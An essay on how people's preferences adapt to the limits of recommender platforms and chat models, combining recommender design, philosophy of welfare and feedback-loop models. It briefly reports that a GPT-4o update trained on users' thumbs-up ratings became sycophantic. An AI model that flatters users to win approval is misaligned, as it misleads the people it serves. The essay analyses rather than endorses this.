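# Preferences adapted to the limits of AI systems and recommender platforms

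## How a preference can adapt to a platform or an AI system

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes because their options are limited. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable of a fox who fails to reach a bunch of grapes and then declares them sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named the phenomenon in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book about how rationality can go wrong. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Standard of Living* (1985) that the strength of people's desires is an unfair measure of how well they live, because the poorest people in a society learn to want only what they can get.

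The philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to a later edition of Elster's book that the fable is not strictly a case of adaptive preference. The fox holds a false belief, since the grapes are not sour. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would have had an adaptive preference without making any mistake. Holton adds that the change happens "behind his back", through a blind causal process, unlike the discipline of a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want less. Elster's own concern was welfare. In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016) in the reissue, he observes that a utilitarian who relied on the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, although the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects not to get them. Philosophers disagree about how far such a preference can still be a guide to what is good for someone.

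Recommender systems, voice assistants and chat models also make some things easy to get and others hard or impossible. A viewer on a platform full of short clips might lose the taste for long documentaries. A student whose chat model writes only tidy, agreeable prose might come to like it. Unlike the vine in the fable, which stays the same whatever the fox decides about grapes, a recommender can change in response to its users. Engineers retrain it on what users do, so a viewer who stops watching documentaries may later be offered fewer of them.

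### How the systems learn

A recommender is an algorithm that selects, from a large stock of items, the few that a particular user will see. Companies keep many of the details to themselves, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, put together the common design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove forbidden material. A quick, rough algorithm then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to 500 or so candidates. For each candidate a slower model predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on, and the system combines the predictions in a weighted sum, roughly

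score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + …

where the w's are weights that reflect how much each response matters to the platform. The system sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order somewhat for variety, and displays the top of the list. It logs what the user does next, and the log becomes training data for later versions of the predicting model. The general word for these measured responses (clicks, watch time, return visits) is engagement. No real platform ranks on engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues stress, and the sum may also contain penalties for things like low-quality news. Still, predicted responses make up its core. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists a good number of them, down to the chance that a user will skip the first post in the feed.

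An item can drop out of this process early, and then nobody finds out whether the user would have liked it. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) defines the candidate stage formally. In slightly simplified notation, the candidates for a user u are

C(u) = {i ∈ I : sim(f(u), f(i)) ≥ τ}

Here I is the whole stock of items, f(u) and f(i) are lists of numbers that represent the user and the item, sim measures how similar the two lists are, and τ is a cut-off. The system does not score or show items below the cut-off, so the user cannot respond to them and the log contains no evidence for or against them. This gap is called censored feedback. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025), a review of 228 industry papers, reports that newly listed products in online shops may get too little exposure for long periods because they have little or no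 history of interaction. The obvious remedy is exploration, which means showing some items that the system does not currently rate highest, though each one takes the place of an item with a better predicted response.

A logged response also doesn't always mean that the user liked the post. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers surveyed each user's values, then examined the user's feed of followed accounts and the feed selected by X's algorithm. Posts at odds with the user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them, which the researchers attribute to people engaging with what angers them. This finding concerns what the system treats as interest and doesn't establish whether anyone's values changed.

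A chat model has no stock of items to rank, but its developers tune it on similar feedback from people. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, then adjust the chat model so that its answers get higher predictions. They can also use ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI reported that its update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to increase, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. The company also tests promising versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Users' behaviour can therefore affect both the training and the choice of which version to release, and one person's ratings can change the answers other people get. OpenAI conceded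 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Six histories behind one log entry

Suppose a music service records that a listener opened its home page thirty times in one month and played the chart playlist each time. Call the playlist A, and let B be the jazz she might have played instead. A recommender that trains on this record will raise its estimate of how much she likes A, but at least six different histories could explain the thirty plays.

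A listener's taste may have changed. A year ago she would have chosen jazz, but her music service had little of it, and now she would choose chart music even if the service had a full jazz catalogue.

It may also be that she would still choose jazz but has given up on finding any good jazz there. Sen describes this kind of lowered expectation in his lectures. When people do not desire things beyond their means, he writes, the reason may be "only an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment".

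In accommodation, by contrast, a person changes how she speaks, types or clicks so that the system works, but she still wants what she wanted before. For example, suppose the search box fails on the name of her favourite jazz trio. The trio has one song on the chart playlist, so she opens the playlist and taps through from that song to the albums.

Strategic behaviour could produce the same thirty plays. Suppose the listener tried one jazz record last spring, her home page filled with jazz for a fortnight, and she has kept jazz off this account ever since. She now considers what the system will show her later when she decides what to click. Platforms encourage some of this behaviour. Meta tells Instagram users that "Not Interested" will make the system try to demote similar posts, and that saving a post can bring more like it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents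 a mathematical model of people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences from large changes.

Exit can mislead analysts when they combine the entries of many listeners. The single listener liked the charts all along, and her entry records that fairly. But if 600 of 1,000 listeners prefer the charts and 400 prefer jazz, and 300 of the jazz lovers cancel their subscriptions, the share who prefer the charts rises from 60 to about 86 per cent. The audience then seems to have shifted towards the charts, although no one has changed their mind.

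Finally, the system may never have shown her jazz. Her tastes haven't changed, and she would have played jazz if it had appeared on her page. A wish like this, which leaves no trace in the data because the system never shows its object, is called latent demand. Suppose the system starts with an estimate of 0.6 for the probability that she will play the charts and 0.4 for jazz, and always displays whichever has the higher estimate. She plays what is there, so the estimate for the charts climbs towards 1 while the estimate for jazz stays at 0.4, even if she would have chosen jazz over the charts every time. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) makes the general point that a recommender can be biased even if preferences are assumed never to change.

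More plays of the same kind will not distinguish these histories. A record of what appeared on her screen would at least help identify censored feedback. Distinguishing the others depends largely on knowing what she wanted, and there is a limit in principle to what observation can show about that. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both how rational an agent is and what it prefers without making some normative assumptions.

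The service could put good jazz at the top of her page and see whether she plays it. This is a better test than counting plays, but if she passes over the jazz, that doesn't prove her taste has changed. She would probably play it if she had lowered her expectations, was taking a detour through the playlist, or had never seen any jazz. But she would leave it alone if she were avoiding jazz for strategic reasons, or if she had always preferred the charts.

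Of the six, only the changed taste can be an adaptive preference in the strict sense, though not every changed taste is one. The listener may have come to like chart music because a friend took her to a concert. Or the service may have played her plenty of both jazz and chart music, and she came to like the charts more. That would be a preference shift, a change in what she wants that the system caused, but it would not come from any limit on what she could get. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes to judge such shifts against the way a user's preferences would have changed with no recommender at all. To identify an adaptive preference, we need a narrower comparison, with the same listener on the same service but with jazz readily available. If she would have kept her taste for jazz in that case, the scarcity changed it. This makes the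 notion somewhat broader than Elster's. As the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster had in mind people who reject an aspiration because its frustration hurts, whereas the listener may have felt no frustration and simply got used to what the service played.

The exclusion of lowered expectations seems most open to dispute, since Sen describes underdogs who adjust their desires to what is feasible. But he distinguishes desiring from valuing, and a person can still value what she no longer dares to desire. A listener who would take the jazz as soon as she believed it was available still ranks it above the charts. Robeyns also cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning against "psychologizing structural constraints", that is, attributing to someone's mind what is really a fact about her situation. Anyone who infers a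 changed taste from thirty plays by a listener who never saw B makes this mistake.

### The three links of the loop

In a self-confirming loop, a system's estimate of what users want produces data that agree with the estimate, even if other options would suit the users better. For example, the listener's preferences would adapt to a page full of chart music, the service would retrain on her plays, and her next page would contain even less jazz, giving her more to adapt to.

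This story is plausible, but evidence for one link is easily mistaken for evidence of the whole. Each link needs its own evidence because any of them can fail while the others hold. A listener's preferences may adapt on a service that never retrains on her data. A service may retrain but reserve a tenth of every page for exploration, which keeps the range of options from narrowing. Options may also narrow through censored feedback when no preferences have adapted.

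Evidence that users adapt has to come from real people. Perhaps the cleanest design is an experiment that limits the options of a randomly chosen group, lifts the limit, and then records what they choose. Surveys and interviews can reveal lowered expectations and deliberate tactics, which usage logs do not distinguish from liking, though people may misremember what they used to want. Simulated users are a poor substitute. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated with large language models scrolled through a film service that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to rate those two genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. The result is suggestive, but language models train on a great deal of text about how people warm to the familiar, and the ratings may reflect that text more than any process in viewers.

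To study the learning link, researchers need to know what goes into the training data and what difference it makes. Company documents can establish what goes in, as OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up data does. To measure the difference, researchers must compare systems that have learned from adapted users with systems that have not, and outsiders rarely have the access to do this on a live platform. The comparison is easier to make in simulation. Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, ask how to tell whether a food recommender fosters unhealthy eating or merely reflects what people already like, and they use simulated users to isolate the system's effect. How far such results apply to real platforms depends on the psychology the researchers assume. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference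 Models*, simulated different psychological models of how preferences change and found that they behaved differently. Researchers can likewise use mathematical models to work out when a loop must close under certain assumptions about users, but not to find out whether users meet those assumptions.

Narrowing is probably the easiest link to measure, but the results are easy to misread. A platform can assign users at random to different recommenders and measure the range of items that each group sees or plays. But the range for each person can narrow while the range across the population stays the same. For example, every listener's page may shrink to a single genre, but if different listeners get different genres, the service as a whole can play as much jazz as before. A field experiment that found narrower pages would also not show whether listeners had stopped wanting jazz or would go straight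 back to it if it returned.

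## When an adapted preference still shows what is good for a person

Jean de La Fontaine ended his version of the fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox had not done better than to complain. Elster opened *Sour grapes* with these verses, which pose a problem for the view that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes, so on this view he is missing nothing.

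Satisfaction here has the technical sense defined in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*: the world satisfies someone's preference that p if and only if p is true. She need not feel anything, or even know that p is true. So if a listener wants jazz and her music service has hardly any, there are two ways to remove the mismatch. The service can buy jazz, or the listener can stop wanting it, which costs the service nothing.

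Whether a person becomes better off by losing a frustrated want depends on how one counts. Suppose a listener wants chart music and jazz but gets only chart music. If welfare is the number of satisfied wants minus the number of frustrated ones, she starts at 1 − 1 = 0. Once she stops wanting jazz, she is at 1 − 0 = 1, so she is better off although she hears the same music as before. A defender of the view can avoid this result by counting only satisfied wants, which leaves her at 1 throughout. But then the service could delete its last jazz records without making her worse off, which was Elster's complaint about the fox. In an earlier essay, also called *Sour grapes*, he held that every variety of utilitarianism has this problem, whether it totals or averages welfare and whether it judges single acts or general rules.

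A common refinement counts only the preferences that a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. Fumagalli (2025) argues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that such theories survive the best-known objections. The refinement corrects the preference of the fox in the fable, who is wrong about the grapes. It helps less with Holton's other fox, who simply stops wanting them. Similarly, a listener can know a great deal about jazz and still not care to hear it.

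### Three changed preferences

Philosophers' accounts are easier to compare on specific cases, such as that of the listener mentioned earlier. Two years ago she wanted jazz, but her service rarely played it, and now she would skip a jazz track if one came on.

Then imagine a woman who speaks a regional dialect at home. Her voice assistant kept mishearing her, so she began to address it in the standard language. At that point she was only accommodating the machine, but over the years she has also stopped wanting it to understand her dialect. (She is invented; what real dialect speakers report is an empirical matter.)

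A man uses a chat model for questions about his health and his taxes. He used to ask for sources he could check, but he often could not find the ones it gave, so he now prefers answers without references.

In each case the wish itself has gone. If the missing option appeared tomorrow, these people would turn it down, at least at first.

### Deprivation and flourishing

Sen rejected desire as a measure of how well people live. He would look instead at capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. For the dialect speaker, the question is whether she can get the assistant to ring her daughter by asking in the words she would use at home. She can't, and her contentment doesn't change that.

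Everyone lacks countless capabilities, most of which don't matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore listed ten that she considers central to a decent human life, including bodily health, play, affiliation with other people, and the use of imagination and thought. On her view, as Robeyns summarises it, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their wants. Jazz is not on the list, and the listener has plenty of other music to play. The dialect speaker's case is harder, because affiliation in Nussbaum's sense includes being treated as someone of equal worth. If the woman gave up on her dialect after a lifetime of hearing that it was bad grammar, Nussbaum would have reason to distrust her contentment. She probably would not if the woman gave up because of a poor microphone.

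Anyone who writes a list of what is good for people may be accused of imposing her own values. The natural remedy is to let the people concerned write it, but Robeyns points out that a group that has learned to expect little may leave out the things it has given up on. For example, if a company asked dialect speakers which features they wanted in a voice assistant, the speakers who had adapted most could be the least likely to mention dialect.

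Under Khader's more demanding 2011 definition, a preference is adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the rest.

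The listener probably meets only the last condition. She would have kept her taste for jazz if there had been more of it, but her basic flourishing hardly depends on which genre she plays. The chatbot user's preference may well threaten his basic flourishing when he asks about doses of medicine, and he would presumably still want sources if the chatbot had given him good ones. It is much less clear that a run of useless references counts as bad conditions in Khader's sense. Whether the definition applies to the dialect speaker depends on what the assistant controls. It does not apply if the assistant plays the radio, but it might if she lives alone and uses the assistant to call for help.

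Khader also warns of mistakes that outsiders make when they look for adaptive preferences. They may overlook a trade-off, as the chatbot user may have knowingly given up sources for speed. They may also fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. An engineer who speaks only the standard language could easily assume that every dialect speaker longs to use her dialect with machines, when some would find it absurd. Khader advises practitioners who suspect adaptation to begin by talking with the people concerned about how the preference affects their lives, and to work with them to find a strategy for change.

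### Whether the history matters

Elster defines adaptive preferences without reference to a good life. He objects to the hidden process that removes the fox's desire for the grapes, but not to character planning, his term for deliberately shaping one's own desires.

A preference that comes from learning is also different from an adaptive one. Someone who has lived both in the country and in town may come to prefer the town because he has learned what each is like. Elster expects this kind of preference to survive a move back to the country, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change again. Suppose two men now ask a chat model the same questions, and neither asks for sources any more. One stopped after he looked up two hundred references and found that the answers held up. The other met so many dead links that he came to think of sources as pedantry, and never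 noticed why. Elster would worry only about the second man.

A preference with a hidden cause is not obviously a worse guide to a person's good. The philosopher Ben Colburn argued that preferences are defective if they arise through covert influences, which affect people without their awareness. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with such preferences. Everyday examples seem to support Bruckner. Many people love the food they grew up with because their parents served it. Few of them noticed this influence, but we don't conclude that they benefit less from eating the food they love.

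Dale Dorsey went further in 2017, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He takes no stand on whether the standard examples are problematic, but he argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. One way to test this claim is to compare the listener with a neighbour who grew up among jazz records but has always loved chart music. If an evening of chart hits does the neighbour good, it is difficult to see why it should do the listener less good because her service offered little jazz. And if the chatbot user takes the wrong dose because he no longer checks, the same habit would harm a man who had never wanted sources.

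Research on how preferences form makes it even harder to treat adaptation as a special defect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews findings from psychology, economics and the study of human–computer interaction, and concludes that people construct many of their preferences as they go along. For example, after choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference before. Tools also direct attention to some possibilities and away from others. If any influence from the available options disqualified a preference as evidence of what is good for a person, few preferences would qualify.

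*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, which answers Dorsey directly, keeps part of Elster's suspicion. According to the paper, some adaptive preferences involve a particular error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons on which the new preference rests. The chatbot user might be an example. He has always wanted reliable answers, and he says that he still gets them. But by "reliable" he used to mean that he could trace the answer to a source, and now he means that it usually sounds right. This account gives no reason to suspect the preference of the listener, who may not have reasoned about jazz at all.

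Dorsey's argument seems right about the value of what a person now enjoys. It is a weaker reason to ignore how her taste changed, because she may have lost something in the change. Suppose an evening of chart music is now worth 6 to a listener and an evening of jazz 4, but jazz would still be worth 8 to her if it had stayed in the catalogue. Chart music is now the better choice for her, and a service that forced jazz on her would make her evening worse. But she still gets 2 less from each evening than she would have if the jazz had stayed. Her present preference is therefore a good guide to what to play tonight, but it does not justify the catalogue that produced it. Comparing these numbers puts her earlier and later tastes on a single scale, which is a large assumption. Simulations that score a system by users' earlier or later preferences have to make some choice of this kind.

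### The person's own appraisal

If the history of a preference does not settle its worth, perhaps the person's own judgment can. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes many adaptive preferences that are fully rational and worth pursuing. He identifies the worthwhile ones by how the person herself appraises them. On this view, a runner who comes to prefer swimming after injuring her knee has a preference worth pursuing if, on reflection, she is glad to have it.

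On this account, somebody would have to tell the listener what happened to her taste and ask what she thinks of it. She might not mind, and keep playing chart music. Or she might be annoyed and wish she still enjoyed the records she used to love. In that case she still wants chart music, but that preference no longer shows what is good for her.

One difficulty is that the standards a person uses to judge a preference can adapt along with it. The dialect speaker may approve of speaking "properly" to the assistant because she has absorbed the view that her dialect is vulgar. The chatbot user may have formed his idea of a good answer from thousands of the same chat model's answers. The literature that Kanwal and Tran review also suggests that asking people about their preferences partly creates the preferences they report. An interviewer who asks the dialect speaker whether she minds changing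 how she speaks may be giving her a view on something she had never thought about.

Still, it is hard to see who else should have the final say on a person's taste in music. Khader's practitioner also has to ask people what they think, but Khader's definition can count a preference as adaptive even after the person has calmly endorsed it, if it meets the other conditions. This gives outsiders too much authority over matters of taste, though it seems about right when someone prefers the wrong dose of a medicine.

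### Where the verdicts part

The table takes the cases as described. Several entries include an "if" because the case description does not settle a fact that the account's verdict depends on.

| Account | Listener who stopped wanting jazz | Speaker who stopped wanting to be understood in dialect | Chatbot user who stopped wanting sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | Little cause for concern if she can easily get jazz elsewhere | Her contentment is poor evidence, since she still cannot use the assistant as she speaks | His contentment is poor evidence if he cannot tell good answers from bad |
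| Nussbaum | Not deformed | Deformed if contempt for the dialect lies behind it | Deformed if ignorance or unreflective habit keeps him from thinking for himself |
| Khader | Not adaptive | Adaptive only if something basic depends on the assistant and the conditions were bad | The same, with the conditions in more doubt |
| Elster | Suspect if frustration drove the taste out, but not if she just got used to the charts | Suspect if it happened behind her back, but not if she decided on it | Suspect after dead links, but not after successful checks |
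| Bruckner | A good guide if she stands by it | A good guide if she stands by it | A good guide if he stands by it |
| Dorsey | The scarcity of jazz is beside the point | What matters is what she loses, not why she stopped minding | What matters is whether unchecked answers harm him |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the listener, and none would take away her chart music. They disagree less than one might expect about the chatbot user, because his preference is partly a belief about means. He presumably still wants his tax return to be correct. Kanwal and Tran distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to commitments and values, and his practical goal has not changed. If the unchecked answers are often wrong, his preference for doing without sources defeats his own purpose, and an informed-preference theorist can say so without a theory of adaptation.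 The listener has no further purpose that one could use to show that she is mistaken.

The main disagreement is over the dialect speaker. Suppose she is a retired teacher who says, after thinking about it, that you talk to a machine the way you fill in a form. On Bruckner's account, her preference counts. Nussbaum would want to know what school inspectors used to tell the teacher about her accent, and Elster would ask whether she reached the view by thinking or found that she already held it. Sen could accept everything she says and still note that the assistant does less for her than for her neighbour in the capital. I think Sen's point holds whatever we decide about her preference, because it concerns what the assistant can do.

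It also matters for retraining, because a preference may be a good guide for the person who has it but a bad basis for deciding what to offer everyone else. Even if the teacher is right about her own good, her recordings in the standard language contain no evidence about how well the assistant would serve her grandson, who does want to speak dialect to it.

### From a click to a person's good

All of these accounts assume that we know what the person prefers. A recommender has only a record of her behaviour, so anyone who says that it gives people what is good for them must first infer their preferences from their choices, and then infer what is good for them from those preferences.

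Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how these three things are related. Recommenders are usually said to estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to find items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck observe that this justifies the system by its effects on welfare, with the satisfaction of preferences as the criterion. Yet most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and instead alludes to older economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. Economists made a similar diagnosis of the industry in Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech*. They trace the use of engagement metrics to the theory of revealed preference, on which people's choices show what they prefer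 and so what makes them better off.

Sen attacked that theory in the 1970s. Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2025) explains his point with the example of someone lighting a cigarette. An observer can't tell from the act whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Adaptation adds a difficulty at the next step, from preference to well-being. Even if the service could prove that the listener prefers chart music, that would not show whether she is better off than she would have been with a fuller catalogue.

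Fumagalli defends the informed-preference view of welfare against several objections, including that nobody can reconstruct what people would want if they were fully informed. If that defence works, recommender researchers have a respectable theory of welfare to adopt. But they would have to choose a particular version of it and explain why watch time measures informed preferences, since viewers often swipe before they have considered anything. Fumagalli's defence therefore does not answer Khosrowi and Beck, who ask researchers to do both.

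Some researchers have begun to separate choice from welfare in their designs. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on suggesting places to go, notes that two people who visit the same places may differ in how they weigh the journey against the pleasure of being there. It proposes that a recommender should sometimes make no suggestion, or suggest something safer, when a trip could well leave the user worse off. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) elicited people's preferences before they saw any recommendations. When the algorithm then served only the user's interest, people chose options with a higher expected value. Measuring preferences beforehand gives the researcher a standard that does not depend on the later choices. But it would not reveal an adaptation that was complete before the experiment began,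 and neither would the more cautious travel recommender.

### Wanting to want something else

Brown points out that behaviour fails to show whether people endorse the desires they act on. He builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. People live authentically, in one sense of the word, when they act on motives they wholeheartedly endorse. One of Brown's examples is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire and truly wants to paint.

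Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on signals that correlate poorly with those desires. For example, if he stops at a video for twelve seconds, he might have enjoyed it, hate-watched it or been talking to his spouse, but in each case the system is likely to show him similar videos. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song as evidence that people act against their considered wishes online. The experiment let people set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

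The experiment supports the claim about self-control better than the claim about design. It shows that many people want to use their phones less, but those people may still be quite happy with what they see there. How poorly clicks track second-order desires has to be measured, and it presumably varies between platforms, some of which also use surveys and "not interested" buttons. "By design" therefore looks too strong as a claim about every recommender, though it fits one that learns from watch time alone.

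Brown's argument is also limited when people approve of their adapted preferences. It applies to the listener who is sorry to have lost her taste for jazz, since she has a second-order desire that her feed does nothing to serve. If she has come to approve of her new taste, her desires no longer conflict, and Brown's criterion gives no grounds for objection. The same is true of the dialect speaker who is proud of her standard pronunciation. Bruckner's appraisal test has the same weakness, but Brown is less exposed to it because he makes self-understanding a second part of authenticity. A person who does not know that the catalogue changed her taste lacks some of that self-understanding, even if she approves of the taste.

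Brown thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. He mentions the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines. But he also invents a case in which a recommender misleads someone. Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a stream of conservative religious posts, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and pulls away from her relatives. The system is actually showing her the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown concludes that recommenders should explain their suggestions and ask users what they want to see. A note saying "we have few jazz recordings" would be enough to stop the listener from mistaking a gap in the catalogue for a fact about herself.

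### Whether a platform deprives anyone

A reader may object that the vocabulary of adapted preferences is out of place here. Sen wrote about people who were ill-fed and unsheltered. The listener subscribes to a music service and could subscribe to another with more jazz for a similar price. The chatbot user can go to a library. Grouping them with the destitute makes light of destitution and encourages companies to decide that their customers do not really want what they choose. Khader's definition supports the objection because it requires conditions that are bad for basic flourishing. Elster also supports it in a way, since he suggested that necessity cannot have shaped a person's desire to do something if the person is free both to do it and not to do it.

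The objection succeeds as a defence of the music service against the charge of seriously harming its listener. Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts never covered her case, and it would be a mistake to stretch them to include it.

This does not apply to all platforms and all users. Switching helps only if the alternatives differ in the way that matters to the user. If every voice assistant on sale mishears a dialect, its speakers cannot find one that understands them by switching. Elster's test also requires the person to know that she is free, and a user who has concluded that chat models cannot give good sources will not look for one that can. Some users are already deprived of something when they come to the platform. A man who asks a chat model about his medicine because he cannot afford a doctor has no real alternative.

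Evidence from outside technology suggests that people can have an option and still be adapted to its absence. Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to. This finding calls for caution because David Clark, whom Robeyns also cites, found only limited support for the adaptation argument in research on poor countries, and because it concerns schooling and poverty, which are very different from playlists.

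A better reply does not depend on the listener being deprived. Even if she is rich and could join many other services, her choices are still poor evidence that the catalogue suits her or that other listeners would not miss the jazz. This does not justify overruling her, but the service can put some jazz back, tell her why it disappeared, and let her skip it.

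## Mathematical models of users and recommenders that change each other

When a music service starts showing a listener jazz again, it learns whether she still wants it, and the answer can depend on how long the service waited. Suppose her appetite for something is the probability that she plays it when it appears on her screen. Her true appetite is 0.5 for the chart playlist (A) and 0.6 for jazz (B). The service estimates 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so it shows only A.

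Suppose first that her tastes never change. She plays A half the time, so an engineer who checks the forecasts finds no error, and censored feedback hides the mistake about B. If the service offered B to a hundred listeners like her, about 60 would play it, whether it did so after a week or after ten years.

Now let her tastes respond to what she sees. In each round her appetite for A moves a tenth of the way to 0.9, and her appetite for B moves a tenth of the way to 0.3. After t rounds they are

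A = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ and B = 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ

After one round B is still ahead, at 0.57 to 0.54. After two rounds A has overtaken it, and after ten A is at about 0.76 and B at about 0.40. The estimate for B, which was false at the start, has become true. If the engineer tests B only after ten rounds, the test will find none of the latent demand that an early test would have found, and the engineer may well conclude that the service was right about jazz all along.

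The opposite mistake would also have been self-confirming. If the service had shown only B, under the same rule with A and B swapped, B would have reached about 0.80 after ten rounds and A would have dropped to about 0.37. In either case, her appetite for what she is shown approaches 0.9 in the long run. The two services are therefore equally good by her later tastes, and the one that shows jazz is better only by her original tastes.

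The result depends on the assumed rule for how tastes change, and modellers have proposed many. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) put these rules into a common form in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. The user has an internal state, such as her tastes, which changes with what the system shows her. The system also has a state, such as its estimates, which changes with what the user does. Each model consists of these two update rules, plus rules for how tastes produce clicks and how estimates produce recommendations.

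### Interest that grows with clicks

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind presented one of the best-known models in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). It has one user and a set of items. Her interest in item a at time t is a number μₜ(a), which is large and positive if she loves the item and large and negative if she hates it. In each round the system shows her a few items, and she clicks on each with a probability that rises with her interest. In the simulations this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance of a click and an interest of 3 gives about 95 per cent. The system then updates its estimates. Her interest in each item shown also changes, typically rising by a small step if she clicks and falling by the same step if she doesn't. For some items the simulations reversed the signs, so that clicks lowered her interest.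 Her interest in items she isn't shown does not change.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point is certain to exceed any given limit eventually, even if the distance sometimes shrinks again. The interest is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given limit.

Their theorems concern an item that the system keeps showing forever. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. This requirement is so mild that a listener whose interest nearly always falls back after a rise would still meet it, because even a very improbable run of rises will happen in unlimited time.

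Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps be bounded in size and that the average step be at least some fixed amount upwards once interest is high enough, and downwards once it is low enough. The click rule meets these conditions when clicks reinforce interest. At an interest of 3, the user clicks 95% of the time, so her interest rises by 0.9 of a step on average, and at −3 it falls by the same amount. She ends up at one extreme or the other, and if she starts near 0, which one is largely a matter of chance.

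Jiang and colleagues point out that the results carry over to a bounded scale, on which interest moves toward one of the ends. It therefore matters less than it seems that nobody's interest in chart music is infinite.

In a simple special case, each round turns an interest of μ into (1 + k)μ + b. The interest grows exponentially if k is positive but settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0. The listener's interest in A in the calculation above follows this formula with k = −0.1 and b = 0.09, so it settles at 0.9. Her tastes are therefore not degenerate in this sense, yet the false estimate still came true. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, her interest in the jazz she never sees would stay at 0.6, and a late test would still detect it. The model describes how interest in the available items can become extreme, but not how preferences adapt to what is missing.

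### How the recommender speeds or slows the process

Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders, each of which chose 5 items out of 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. The user's interests moved fastest under a system that was given the items that reinforced themselves most strongly, and second fastest under one that was given the user's exact current interests. Two standard learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, followed. Both mix exploration with choosing the apparent favourites. Interests moved by far the slowest under a system that chose at random. Under the other four, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

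Accuracy therefore speeds up the drift towards extreme interests in this model. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed system sped up the drift further, because the system found items that reinforced interest in themselves more strongly than its first choices did. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it. Even showing items at random pushes interests towards extremes, so exploration can delay this outcome but cannot prevent it as long as the set of items is fixed.

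The remedy is to stop showing the same things. A system can cap how many times it shows each item, but it will run out of items unless the stock grows at least in proportion to time. In the simulations, UCB, which tries every new item before returning to old ones, almost stopped the process even with slower growth. Thompson sampling needed proportional growth, and the two fully informed systems did not stop it at any growth rate tested. This remedy may not help a music service much, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and a service that adds thousands of songs a day adds far fewer genres.

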